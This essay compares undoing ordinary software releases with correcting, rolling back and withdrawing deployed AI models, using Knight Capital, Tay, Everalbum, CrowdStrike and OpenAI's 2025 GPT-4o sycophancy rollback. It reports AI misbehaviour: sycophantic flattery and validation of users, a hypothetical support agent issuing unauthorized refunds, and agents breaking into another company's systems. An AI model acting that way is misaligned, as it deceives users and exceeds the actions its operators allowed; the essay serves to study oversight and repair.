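# Correcting, Rolling Back and Withdrawing a Deployed AI Model, Compared with Ordinary Software

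## What it takes to undo a software release and a language model release

A large language model writes text, program code or commands to other software by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its maker adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are products built on such models. Once a company deploys a model to outside users, the model's faults affect those users. It may give bad advice, or flatter people who need contradicting. If it runs as an agent, with permission to act through other software, it may wrongly delete a file or pay out money. The company then has to repair or remove a model that people already depend on.

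Opinions on how hard it is to undo a language model release range from the view that engineers can patch a faulty AI or switch it off like any other program, to the view that nobody can reliably do either to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day).

In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable." This assumes that somebody knows where the model is running and controls the machines. Vermeer thinks a worldwide stop would be almost impossible. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs.

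The essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* argues that if AI starts to go wrong, "we cannot just 'patch the bug'". Its reasoning is that a programmer can find a mistake in ordinary code and remove it for good, whereas a retrained AI that seems fixed has only stopped misbehaving on the prompts somebody tried. Others doubt that companies would use an off switch even if they had one. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on AI risk, argues that the models run in corporate datacenters and that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue.

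A person could consistently believe both statements, because Vermeer is talking about stopping a model and the essay is about repairing one. Stopping, repairing and a couple of actions in between therefore need separate names before we can compare them with their equivalents in ordinary software.

### How engineers undo ordinary software

Programmers write source code as text, and a build tool turns it into the program that runs. They keep the text under version control, where a tool such as Git records every change, who made it and when. If a change made on Tuesday broke a shop's checkout page, a programmer can find it in the record, read it and revert it. Git's manual describes reverting as recording a new change that reverses the effect of an earlier one, often a faulty one. The earlier change remains in the record, and the program keeps whatever the rest of the team has added since Tuesday.

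Then the team rebuilds the program. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code should produce the same program every time it is built. The chapter also recommends small releases, because a release with few changes is easier to roll back.

Most large services also release in stages. The new version, called the "canary", first gets a small share of the traffic while the old version serves everyone else. In Google's worked example, a broken release fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it gets 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, and engineers can compare the two versions' error rates. The software-engineering article *Canary Release* describes undoing the release at this stage as simply rerouting users to the old version until the team has fixed the new one.

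"Rollbacks are normal" at Google, according to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017). The team rolls back first and investigates afterward, and nobody takes a request to roll back as an attack. Hilton is wary of quickly patching the bad release instead, because programmers make mistakes when they write a fix with a manager standing over them, and Google had many times seen a hasty fix fail or make matters worse. Hilton also advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do it once for practice, while nothing is wrong.

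Restoring the old code does not undo everything a release changed. In Hilton's example, a release adds a column to a database. After a rollback, the old program runs on a database that nobody tested it with. To prevent this, developers can first release a version that only adds tolerance for the extra column, then change the database, and only then release the feature. Actions are harder to undo than changes to data. If a program has charged 4,000 customers twice, the company has to refund them separately after the rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of repair "compensating transactions" and recommends that operators identify irreversible actions before they switch on a new version. The advice is about AI agents, but it would apply equally well to a billing program.

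Ordinary software can be harder to undo than the phrase "just revert it" suggests. Even *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, which relies heavily on the contrast between software and AI, concedes in a note that its account of software does not hold for distributed systems or for complex interactions between programs and human processes.

### The layers of a deployed language model

What a customer calls "the AI" is a stack of things that different people made at different times.

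A language model release is built on pretrained weights. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The resulting weights encode a great deal of knowledge, but the model is not yet much use as an assistant.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI post-trains its models. The company takes a pretrained base model and trains it further on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that higher-rated kinds of answer become more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

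Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so an engineer cannot remove it from the finished model. The engineer can restore the pretrained model only from a copy saved before post-training began.

The system prompt is separate from the weights. It is a page or more of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and someone at the company can rewrite it in a text editor without retraining the model. Safety classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block or reroute some of them. The rest of the product is mostly ordinary software, including the app, the stored memory of past conversations, the usage limits, and the routing that decides which version of the model answers each request.

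The top layer, the prompts and tools, often belongs to a different company from the model. Most businesses rent a hosted model rather than train their own. The model runs on computers controlled by its provider or a cloud partner, and the business reaches it over a network. The business writes its own prompts and connects the model to its own tools, such as a program that looks up an order. A fault can start in any of these layers, but the user sees only a bad answer.

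### Why a learned fault has no line to revert

Faults in the product layer or in a customer's tools are ordinary bugs, but faults in the weights are different because of how training works.

Training is a long series of small corrections. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made them better. In its simplest form the rule is

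$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, b_t)$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $b_t$ for the batch of examples, $\eta$ for the size of the step, and $g$ for the gradient, a list of how strongly each weight contributed to the error. One step can move billions of numbers, each by a tiny amount.

Even if an engineer knew that step 5,000 had taught the model a bad habit, and had a record of that step's changes, subtracting them at the end of training would not generally produce the model that training without that step would have produced. Every later gradient depended on weights that already contained the change. Git has a smaller version of this problem when later edits touch the lines a programmer wants to revert. Git reports a conflict, and the programmer reads both versions and decides what to do. Nobody can yet read a set of weights in that way, though researchers have made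 some progress in working out what parts of a model do.

Bad behaviour in a model rarely comes from a single training step. According to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, it usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of the training data, which no one has read. The essay gives the example of FineWeb, a popular public collection of about 11.25 trillion words that would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Another essay, *AI Is Not Software*, sensibly distinguishes the code that runs the training, which is software that programmers can debug, from the model, which that code has "grown" from data.

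Google wants software releases to be small so that one bad change is easy to undo. OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one updated model. If the combination turns out badly, OpenAI can roll back the whole update, but it has to train again to keep the good adjustments without the bad one.

A company can return to an earlier version of a model, even though single faults within a version are hard to undo. The finished weights are a file or a set of files, so the company can copy them, check that the copy is exact, and load them again a year later. In that respect, going back to an old model is simpler than going back to old source code, because there is nothing to rebuild.

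### Four operations and a refund that nobody authorized

An invented example helps distinguish the operations. An online furniture shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. Its support assistant runs on a hosted model and handles 20,000 conversations a day. One Monday, the provider moves the shop to a new version of the model that post-training has made more accommodating. In about one conversation in 1,000, the assistant now tells a customer whose sofa was delivered three months ago that a refund is on its way. Sometimes it also calls the shop's refund tool, which sends the money.

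The shop's monitoring shows nothing unusual. Google's handbook suggests watching error codes and response times, but each false promise arrives promptly and is marked as a successful request. Customer ratings don't reveal the problem either, since a person who has just been promised a refund is likely to be pleased, so it goes unnoticed until an accountant spots it on Wednesday.

The quickest response is a patch. In ordinary software a patch changes the program itself, but for a language model it is a weaker fix that changes something around the model and leaves the weights alone. The shop can make two patches without asking anyone. It can add a line to its prompt that forbids refund promises on orders older than 30 days, and it can make the refund tool check the delivery date. The line in the prompt only makes such a promise less likely, and a customer with a sad enough story may still get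 one. The refund tool is ordinary code, so once the date check works, no late refund goes out through that tool, whatever the model writes. The provider could also patch the problem by changing a classifier or any instructions it places above the shop's, but that could affect the thousands of other businesses it serves, some of which do give refunds after three months.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many ways a company can respond when a model it hosts turns out to be dangerous. Most are patches in this sense. A provider can block particular users, cap requests per hour, filter the answers, shorten the text that a model can take in at once, or cut off its access to tools. The list is meant to give companies options between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

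A rollback returns the service to a saved earlier version by swapping the entire set of weights. In the example, the provider can do this for everyone by sending traffic back to the old model. The shop can do it on its own if the provider still offers the old model as a pinned version, a fixed and dated version that customers may keep calling until the provider retires it. A rollback stops the sofa promises to the extent that the new version caused them, but it can't fix a fault that every saved version shares. It also removes whatever the new version did better. The weights are only part of what has to be restored. If the shop rewrote its prompt on Monday to suit the new model, the old model now has a prompt that nobody tested it with, which is the same problem as Hilton's database column. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists what a full recovery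 of an agent may need: the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools, the routing, and perhaps a snapshot of the agent's memory.

Retraining changes the weights themselves, and it is the only one of the four operations that could remove the habit while keeping the rest of the update. In the example, this is the provider's job, though some providers let customers do limited further training on a hosted model, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain that copy. The provider might continue training from the current weights with new examples of polite refusals, or go back to a copy from before the bad post-training and repeat that stage with different rewards. It could in principle start again from pretraining, but the cost makes this a last resort.

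Retraining may remove a fault or only teach the model to avoid showing it. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human ratings does not directly remove a dangerous capability but steers the model away from dangerous outputs. Testing can miss a fault that still appears occasionally. If the retrained assistant makes the false promise once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 37% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes roughly 3,000 conversations, and they have to resemble what customers really write. For a fault that appears once in a million conversations, it takes about three million.

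Withdrawal ends access to a model, temporarily or permanently. The shop can switch its assistant off and have staff answer the phones instead. The provider can end access to that version for every customer, and a cloud company that hosts it can cut it off too. A government with the legal power may order any of them to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety policy, which treats rolling a model back and discontinuing it as separate responses to misuse. This distinction is right because a withdrawal, unlike a rollback, may leave customers without an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues divide shutdown further, into forms ranging from taking a model off the market, to cutting the power, to destroying the model and its data.

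Withdrawal is the surest way to prevent new false promises, but it does not undo the 60 or so that the shop has made in writing by Wednesday night. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists what tends to remain after an organisation removes an AI system: wrong entries in its records, routines that staff built around the system, skills they have lost, and people who are still waiting for redress. In its best-documented case, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee later found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Turning the program off did not compensate them, and by government reports in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was not solely to blame, since officials did much of the damage along with it.

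### Five questions for every case

There are many public records of AI failures, but they are not much help in judging how well the repairs worked. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and sorted the reported responses into categories, including corrective and restrictive actions. They say they did not check whether the responses happened or reduced the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that there are no clear pathways for repair when a model acts against its makers' intentions, and names automated rollback to a known-safe copy as a tool that developers could still build. Comparing a trading program with a chatbot therefore requires asking the same questions about both.

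1. How long did it take to stop the harm? The clock starts when the fault first reaches users and ends when new users no longer meet it, so it includes the time people spent noticing and deciding. At the furniture shop that was most of the delay.

2. How long did a proper fix take? A proper fix gives users the service they were supposed to have, without the fault. Switching the assistant off on Wednesday does not count, and neither does going back to the old version if the shop needed something in the new one.

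3. Was the fault removed or only covered? One test is to imagine taking the patch away. If somebody deletes the line about refunds from the shop's prompt and the promises come back, the fault was there all along.

4. What did users lose? This includes the harm from the fault and also the price of the cure. Papernot expects the price to rise as institutions build AI into more of their work, because cutting off the computing power will bring all the legitimate uses to a halt as well.

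5. Who held the switch? It may be the customer, the provider, a cloud company or a government, and they do not always want the same thing.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in October 2026 that an authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, and that companies using advanced AI should not simply rely on its makers' assurances. Some products already give customers a switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. OpenAI changed its internal rule after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.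 When its monitoring raises an alarm, the staff on duty must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

A default like that leaves less of the decision to people who have reasons to wait. Vermeer thinks the cable is easy to unplug but is much less sure that anyone would unplug it, because a company that shuts down its own system loses business and falls behind competitors.

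## Four narrow systems: Knight Capital, Tay, Everalbum and CrowdStrike

Four cases between 2012 and 2024 only partly support the expectation that narrow systems are the easiest to undo. The expectation is reasonable because each such system does a single job, such as sending orders to a stock exchange or grouping photographs by face, and its makers usually know what every part is for. The cases at the trading firm Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike involve code and settings that people wrote by hand. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the face recognition in Everalbum's photo app learned from data and were, somewhat surprisingly, easier to get rid of.

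### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital Americas was a broker in Jersey City that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The details below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

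SMARS, the program that went wrong, was an automated router. It split each customer's order (a "parent" order) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. In the summer of 2012, Knight was adding code to SMARS so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to open on August 1.

The new code was meant to replace an old function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the code remained on the servers and could still run. Knight's programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. "Yes" would now mean that the order belonged to the new scheme. This was safe as long as no server still had Power Peg on it.

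Power Peg had become dangerous in the meantime. It originally counted the shares it had traded from the parent order and stopped sending child orders once that order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time over successive days. One technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not ask a second technician to check, and had no written procedure requiring it to. The staged release, normally good practice, could hardly have revealed the mistake, because the scheme that used the flag had not opened yet.

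When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

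Knight's technical staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. A Google engineer, used to rolling back first, might well have done the same. But those servers still had Power Peg on them, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so more orders set off the behaviour that had been confined to one machine.

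The old code had sat harmlessly on the servers for nine years because nobody was setting the flag. Knight's staff restored that code while the flag was still being set. A database column can cause an old program to fail after a rollback in a similar way, though Knight's failure was more expensive. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop setting the flag, or disconnect SMARS from the market while its staff worked out what had happened.

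Knight needed no outside permission for that. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups did have strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but the tool they were using did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

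Knight also had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Trading opened at 9:30, so staff had about an hour and a half to fix the eighth server at almost no cost.

Stopping the program ended the bad orders but did not cancel the trades, and Knight still had to get out of positions worth billions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

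The SEC also criticised how Knight had dealt with earlier mistakes. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks kept using test data to quote real prices after a disaster-recovery exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send unintended orders.

### Tay: easy to switch off, never repaired

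Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes it as an experimental project of the company's research arm and its Bing unit. It imitated a good-natured young American woman and was meant to be entertaining. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine the way it talked. Its website told visitors that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

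Some users tested what else they could teach Tay. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was parroting racially and politically charged remarks, and that it later began to produce its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse the bot's ability to comment. The fault came in through the feature that Microsoft had set out to study, not through a faulty change made by an engineer that day.

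Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*, and most accounts put the time at about 16 hours. Microsoft ran the bot and controlled its Twitter account, so it could shut Tay down without anyone else's help. The company published an apology that Friday, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

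Repairing Tay was much harder than stopping it. If Microsoft had kept a copy from Wednesday morning, restoring it would have removed anything users had taught Tay since, but the same users could have taught it the same things again. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, said the company would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent". That would have meant deciding which conversations the bot should learn from, and in 2016 nobody had a reliable way to do that.

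On March 30, a week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally reactivated Tay on Twitter while testing it. Tay repeatedly sent its followers the same message, telling them that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and never restored it. The accident was possible because the company had withdrawn Tay without destroying it.

Microsoft could leave Tay unfixed because it was a research project that had been public for less than a day, and no business relied on it. Tay's abuse hurt the people who received it and embarrassed the company, but nobody needed a replacement when it was withdrawn. Tay is therefore a good example of a fast withdrawal but not of a correction, because Microsoft never gave users a version of the chatbot that worked as promised.

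### Everalbum: deleting a model by order

Everalbum made Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. It turned the feature on for every user of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off. The feature first used publicly available face-recognition technology. Everalbum then began to train its own, partly on faces from its users' photos, and later sold the technology to other businesses under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and payments.

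The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* that Everalbum had told users it applied face recognition only if they turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them all until at least October 2019. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017.

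The main problem with Everalbum's models was that active users had not agreed to have their faces used for training. The wrongly kept photos mattered less, because the scripts that collected faces skipped accounts that users had already deactivated. Even the last training set, which Everalbum limited to people who had opted in, relied on a pop-up message in which the company asked only whether Ever could make albums of them and their friends, and did not mention training a product for other companies.

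The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required three deletions. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the "face embeddings" of users who had not given express consent. A face embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a picture of a face to compare it with other faces. Everalbum also had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

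The embeddings needed their own clause because deleting a model does not delete what it has already produced. The words "in whole or in part" covered models trained on mixed data. In all four of its training sets, Everalbum had combined its users' faces with faces from public collections. Nobody can remove the effect of only some faces from the finished weights, just as nobody can remove the effect of a single training step from a language model. The FTC required Everalbum to delete the whole model if any of the training data came from Ever's users.

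The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Requiring a sworn statement was sensible because no inspector can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Everalbum's own privacy policy had warned users that backup copies might survive a deletion. The company could keep material that another law required it to keep, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to describe what it kept and confirm the deletion once the duty ended.

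The Ever photo app had already closed when the FTC announced its settlement, so the FTC did not pull a model out of a running app. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) gives the closing date as August 31, 2020, more than four months before the announcement. Paravision's *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* says the app was losing money and could not compete with the big technology companies' photo storage. Paravision itself stayed in business, and a representative said that its current model used no data from Ever.

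If that is right, the company had already replaced the model before the FTC ordered it to delete the old one. It was used to rebuilding the technology. By the FTC's account, Everalbum assembled four training sets in about two years, and it tested and then discarded the technology built from the first two. The third set came only two months after the second. Face recognition of this kind is also simple to replace because it has a well-defined job, which is to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers. A replacement model has to compute new lists for the stored photos, since one model's numbers generally can't be compared with another's, but a computer can do that unattended. The app could also have kept storing photos without any face recognition, as it had done for its first two years.

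The correction was still slow. Everalbum built its first training set in September 2017, and the order became final three years and eight months later. The order allowed 90 days for deletion, a small part of the total. Most of the delay came before anyone with the power to order a deletion had decided to do so.

In earlier cases against Google and Facebook, the FTC imposed fines of $170 million and $5 billion but let the companies keep models and algorithms derived from the data, according to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". Everalbum was not fined. In a letter to a privacy group, the FTC (2021) explained that the law did not let it seek a fine for a first offence, so losing the models was the heaviest part of the penalty. It may not have been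 a heavy loss, because Paravision said it had stopped using the data. A harder test would be an order to delete a model that a company still relied on and could not quickly rebuild.

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw a file, ten days to repair the machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Its sensor runs on each computer, partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The fault behind the failure of July 19, 2024 was in a settings file that told the sensor which patterns of behaviour to look for. The sensor also contains machine-learning models, but they were not involved.

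CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule that the company added to the sensor in February 2024. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the code that fed the rule supplied only 20 values. This made no difference for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing one. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard there, as did the first four rules it released, in March and April.

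One of two new rules released on July 19 tested the 21st field for a specific value. A validation program, written to expect 21 values, approved the rule. On customers' machines, the list held only 20 values, so the sensor read past the end of it into memory it should not have accessed and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike found the problem quickly. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that first connected after the reversion were safe. The rollback was very simple because the company only had to replace one small file with a good version and publish it centrally.

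Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the bad update had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A crashed machine could not stay connected long enough to download the good file, because it loaded the sensor early as it restarted, as security software is supposed to, and crashed again.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes the work involved in repairing a machine. The first step was to restart it, in the hope that it would download the good file before it crashed. CrowdStrike strongly recommended plugging in a network cable first, because a wired computer gets online considerably faster than one on Wi-Fi. If the machine still crashed, somebody had to start it in a restricted mode, find the bad file and delete it. A machine with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery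 key. Customers had no physical access to servers they rented in a cloud data centre, so one method was to detach the server's disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on July 22, three days after the crash. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, compared with the week before. These percentages include sensors on the many machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair may well have been higher than 3% on July 24 and 1% on July 29. Even on CrowdStrike's figures, restoring the machines took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file.

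Withdrawing the file removed the rule that exposed the original miscount but left the miscount in place, so any new rule with a specific value in the 21st field would have crashed the same machines again. As a stopgap, CrowdStrike changed its checking program to allow only a wildcard in that field. On July 25 it added code to stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and it scheduled that fix for general release on August 9. The last of the new checks was due on August 19, a month after the crash. Programmers could identify the exact number that was wrong, which they can't do with a language model, and a month was a reasonable time for a proper fix.

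Customers bore most of the harm. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* lists 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones, cancelled surgeries, disruption at emergency call centres and millions of hours of manual work. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

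Those customers had very little control over the release. CrowdStrike already sent out new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for this kind of settings file. A company that had deliberately kept an older sensor could still receive the bad file if the sensor was from February 2024 or later. CrowdStrike's reason was that it needed to respond to new attacks quickly, which is fair for a security company, but a short first stage would not have slowed it much. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would probably have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for these files and lets customers choose where and when to install them.

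### Copies, state and dependence

How easily a company can undo a release seems to depend more on where the software is and what surrounds it than on whether people can read it. Being able to read hand-written code helped CrowdStrike and Knight diagnose their problems, but it did not help them much with stopping the damage. With the learned models, nobody needed to understand Tay's inner workings to take it offline, or to read the weights of a face-recognition model to delete it.

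The number of copies matters mostly because more copies are harder to reach. CrowdStrike routinely updated millions of working machines within minutes. The 8.5 million that crashed were difficult to repair because the fault had cut the connection that was supposed to deliver the fix. Knight had only eight servers, yet failed to update one of them. A maker has even less control when other people have downloaded copies it cannot update.

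State is everything outside the program that affects what it does, such as the flag on Knight's orders or the embeddings that Everalbum's models produced. Knight had so few servers that it could have restored all of them within hours, but the restored code would still have misread the flag. CrowdStrike had very little state to deal with, but far too many machines to restore quickly.

Dependence is a different sort of obstacle because it has nothing to do with how the software works. Microsoft could withdraw Tay at once and leave it offline because nobody relied on it. Airlines and hospitals could not do without their computers for a week while someone deleted a file from each one. Dependence also makes people reluctant to shut a system down. Disconnecting SMARS would have meant turning away customers' orders on the morning a new service opened, and Knight's staff kept looking for a repair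 while losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

Software is easy to undo when its maker can reach all the copies, the state around it is simple and not much depends on it. Tay met all three conditions, but few paid products do. A hosted language model meets the first better than Falcon did, because customers never receive a copy. It does worse on the third, because hundreds of millions of people may be used to the way it responds.

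## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model that answered most users by default, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29. This is probably the clearest public case of a company successfully rolling back a large language model, although the restored version was also somewhat sycophantic.

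The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of honesty. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI described more serious effects, saying the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How OpenAI made the update

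OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since its launch in May 2024, each time with new post-training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. The one that OpenAI released, called HH inside the company, combined several changes that had each looked useful on its own, including new ways of using feedback from users, changes to memory and fresher training data.

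One change added a reward to reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

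Some invented numbers show how two harmless changes can combine to do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan and the model writes two answers. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $\lambda$ is the share of the total reward that comes from the thumbs signal, the totals are

$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-\lambda) + 0.4\lambda$

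$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-\lambda) + 0.9\lambda$

Suppose that two changes to the training each add 0.15 to $\lambda$, which starts at zero. An engineer who tests either change alone finds that the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to about 0.65. With both changes, $\lambda$ is 0.30 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. The margin is tiny, but training applies it repeatedly, so the model gradually learns to flatter.

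OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then three days later blamed the combination of changes. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to see whether the flattery went away, so it is hard to know how much that signal contributed.

### Why the tests passed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran a candidate through offline tests, which involve no real users. These were fixed sets of questions, some on subjects such as maths and coding and some that tested its personality. Separate safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. HH did well offline, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. A sycophancy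 test was possible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the test then measured whether users were pleased. Such a test can catch an update that people dislike but is very poor at catching one that pleases them too much. The furniture shop's customer ratings had the same weakness.

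Controlled experiments support this explanation, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot made to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

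*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people do not always want more flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. They rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The ordinary chatbot already leaned towards whatever the participant was inclined to do, so the two studies are compatible if people like some flattery but do not always want more.

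That would fit the public complaints about HH better than it fits the A/B test. The trial users may have liked HH for other reasons. OpenAI had also tried to improve HH's problem-solving in science and maths, and an A/B test compares whole models, so it can't easily show which changes people liked.

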